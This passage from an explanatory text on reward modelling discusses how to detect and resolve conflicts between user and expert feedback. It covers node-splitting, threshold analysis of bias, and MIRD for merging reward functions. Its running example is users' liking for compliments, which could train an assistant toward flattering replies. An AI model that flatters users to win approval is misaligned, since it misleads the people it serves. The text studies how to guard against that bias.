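Sources can conflict without judging the same pair of replies. Suppose users put a frank reply 0.1 ahead of a neutral one, and the neutral reply 0.6 behind an agreeable one, with a standard error of 0.1 for each gap. Reward gaps add up, so the users' indirect estimate puts the frank reply 0.5 behind the agreeable one, with a standard error of 0.14. If experts compare these two replies directly and put the frank one 0.4 ahead, with a standard error of 0.2, the two estimates differ by 0.9, or 3.7 standard errors.

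*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis and colleagues, 2013) generalizes this comparison to any network of linked quantities and data. In its method, called node-splitting, the analyst makes two copies of one quantity, estimates each from a separate part of the evidence, and checks whether the difference between the two estimates is compatible with zero. The conflict p-value is twice the posterior probability that the difference lies on the less likely side of zero, so a small value indicates conflict.

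They applied it to a model of HIV among pregnant women that combined 12 data sources. Two sources conflicted with the rest. One estimated how many of the women had recently injected drugs, and the other estimated how common HIV was among those who had. They also applied it to a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic and found conflict in the children's age groups but not in the adults', where the blood-test surveys were too small to reveal any.

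In the influenza model, the conflict led to an implausibly low estimate of the proportion of infections that cause symptoms, without a poor fit to any data set. A reward model could similarly fit conflicting sources by moving the experts' β towards zero. The company should therefore check the fitted reliabilities and bias terms as well as how closely the model fits the data.

The company can split a node in a reward model by giving users and experts separate values for one reward gap, or for the weight on one feature, while both groups share the rest of the network. Each split requires another fit, and testing many splits will produce some false alarms, so Presanis and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the problem to choose which ones to test. The usual tests also can't assess a comparison that has no direct evidence. *Path-Based Approach for Detecting and Assessing Inconsistency in Network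 Meta-Analysis* (2025) addresses this by treating direct evidence as one of many possible paths between two treatments and measuring how much the paths' estimates differ.

A shared bias can go unnoticed even in a well-connected network. If users like praise and so add a fixed amount to the score of each flattering reply, the differences between their scores still add up correctly along every path, and their feedback looks perfectly consistent.

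### Varying the bias until the decision changes

The company can ask how much bias would reverse its decision, as it did for the frank reply. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) did this for a comparison of weight-loss programmes in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*. The original analysis favoured low-fat diets. They altered the estimate for each of ten comparisons in small steps and recorded when the recommendation changed. For six comparisons, a bias of 5 kg in either direction did not change it. For three, a bias of about 1 kg, which they considered plausible, would have switched the recommendation to low-carbohydrate diets.

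Standard ratings of evidence quality did not predict which comparisons were critical, either for these diets or for a set of osteoporosis drugs. The decision may therefore depend on a fairly good source and be little affected by a poor one.

*Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2017) replaced the repeated analyses with a formula, which divides the estimated difference between the best option and its rival by the influence of the suspect data on that difference. For a weighted average, the influence is those data's share of the weight. The table applies the formula to the company's pooled gap of 0.23.

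| Sources with the same bias | Share of the weight | Bias that removes the advantage of compliments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one source | 33% | 0.70 |
| Both user sources | 67% | 0.35 |
| All three | 100% | 0.23 |

Testing the sources for bias one at a time makes the decision look safer than it is. The bias of 0.7 needed to change the decision may seem unlikely in the rankings alone, but half that amount is enough if the clicks share it.

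The company should vary its uncertainty about the bias as well as the bias's expected size. Caldwell and colleagues treat the bias as known and argue that allowing for uncertainty would raise the thresholds. But the thresholds may not rise when the suspect sources are the ones supporting the decision, because uncertainty shifts weight to the sources that oppose it. Even if the users' shared bias has a mean of zero, the pooled gap is negative when the bias's standard deviation exceeds about 0.13. The company's assessors gave the users' length bias a standard deviation of 0.3, so a similar allowance here would overturn a recommendation to add compliments.

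No simple formula covers a neural reward model, so the company can assume a bias, subtract it from the users' log-odds during fitting, and repeat the fit with a series of other bias values until the assistant's preferred reply changes.

### Comparing what the reward models choose

These checks require a way to tell whether two reward models differ. Raw scores are a poor guide because their scale is arbitrary, and even a high correlation between them can mislead. Suppose one model scores three replies 3.0, 2.9 and 0, and another scores them 2.9, 3.0 and 0. The correlation between the scores is 0.998, but the models give different replies the highest score.

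The company can first take a fixed set of messages, with several replies to each, and count how many pairs of replies the two reward models rank in opposite orders. The set should include replies from assistants trained on each reward model, because two models that agree on ordinary replies may disagree about the unusual ones that training favours.

Rankings still don't show what the assistant will do. A quick approximation is to have each reward model pick the best of, say, 16 replies and count how often the picks differ. For the comparisons that matter most, the company should train an assistant with each reward model and have trusted raters judge the replies that differ. If leaving out the users' clicks changes many scores but hardly any replies, the conflict over those clicks matters little in practice.

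### Errors and differences in values

People can disagree because they want different things, whereas everything so far has treated disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong. Suppose an encouraging reply serves beginners better, by a reward gap of 1, and a frank reply serves experienced investors better by the same amount. With equal numbers of each, the average gap is zero, and the reward model scores the replies as equally good although neither group considers them so.

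Weighting by precision makes this worse. If beginners supply nine-tenths of the rankings, they get about nine-tenths of the weight. That is reasonable when everyone is estimating the same quantity, but here the weights determine how much each group's interests count. The company could let the reward depend on the user. If one reply has to serve everybody, the company needs to choose the weights on grounds of fairness and say so.

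Disagreement caused by real differences is hard to separate from disagreement caused by bias. Deeks and colleagues think that both contribute to heterogeneity in most medical cases. Wolters points out that if effects may vary between populations, a difference between their results could come from that variation or from bias, and suggests applying several methods to the same data to locate the biases.

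The company could ask the same users for rankings at first sight and again after an hour with the facts. If users change their rankings, their first ones were probably errors by the standard of the company's target question. If two groups still disagree after the hour, a difference in values becomes more likely, though both could still share a misunderstanding or know different things. Repeating the question immediately would be less useful, because a liking for praise can be as stable as a considered preference.

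### What to do when the sources conflict

The company should first check for mistakes, such as a label that records the rejected reply as the chosen one. If the conflict is real, it can report the sources separately. Deeks and colleagues say that an average may mislead when results vary considerably, particularly when they point in different directions. Reporting that users favour compliments by 0.45 and experts oppose them by 0.2 is more useful than reporting a pooled gap of 0.23.

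The assistant still has to act when two learned reward functions conflict, and *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies how it can do so. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Either her words or her actions are misleading, and a method that relies on only one of them could assign high confidence to the wrong reward function.

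Multiplying the likelihoods doesn't solve this, because no reward function explains both sources well. With normal errors, the result is also far too confident. The company's pooled standard error is 0.058 whether its three estimates conflict or match exactly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a broad distribution over reward functions instead, and propose four criteria for it:

- **Mixed weights.** Each source may be wrong about different features, so the distribution should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
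- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, it should include rewards that favour the flights in between.
- **Agreed behaviour.** Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should too.
- **Balance.** The behaviours favoured by the two sources should be about equally common, even if one source uses larger numbers.

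Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines behaviours instead of reward values. It simulates behaviours from agents pursuing each of the two rewards, then infers a single reward function that would explain them all. Repeating this with different proportions of the two sets of behaviours produces the distribution. They prove that following any reward in the distribution does at least as well, measured by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original rewards. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents that pursue the mixed-weight rewards.

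| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Agreed behaviour | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the two rewards | No | No | Partly | No |
| Normal distribution around their average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only in a weak form | Yes |

The methods were tested in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. The robot avoids actions that would prevent it from satisfying other plausible rewards. In one test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, in case both sources were wrong about their favourite and Alice wanted pasta. Which is better depends on how wrong the sources might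 be.

A wide distribution can also make the robot too cautious. When both sources favoured cake, the normal distribution still left about a 22% chance that cake had negative value, and the robot did not bake. MIRD and MIRD-IF handled that case. In another test, they were the least likely to let a large reward for toast overwhelm a small one for cake, although they sometimes did nothing.

These results come from a toy environment with simple rewards, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that MIRD could require too much computation in realistic ones. They also acknowledge that preserving behaviour that both sources agree on is risky if that behaviour is bad. If users and experts both overrate length, MIRD will keep that bias and leave no uncertainty about it. Later methods such as MAVRL and LEOPARD handle more types of feedback, but they still multiply likelihoods when sources conflict.

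To be cautious, the company could have its assistant leave out the compliment, state the main risk, and ask whether the user wants a detailed critique. The assistant would then learn more before committing to either style. Asking every time would be tiresome, so it should ask only when the plausible reward functions favour different replies and the choice matters.

The company can also settle the conflict by collecting a different kind of feedback, because noise isn't the cause and more rankings of the same kind won't help. Suppose 200 users spend an hour with the facts and then judge the replies with compliments again, which gives a standard error of about 0.14. If their gap falls from 0.45 to around −0.2, the compliment appealed mainly at first sight and the experts were right. If it stays near 0.45, the experts misjudged what users want, and the company should follow the users, since its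 target question is about their considered judgement.
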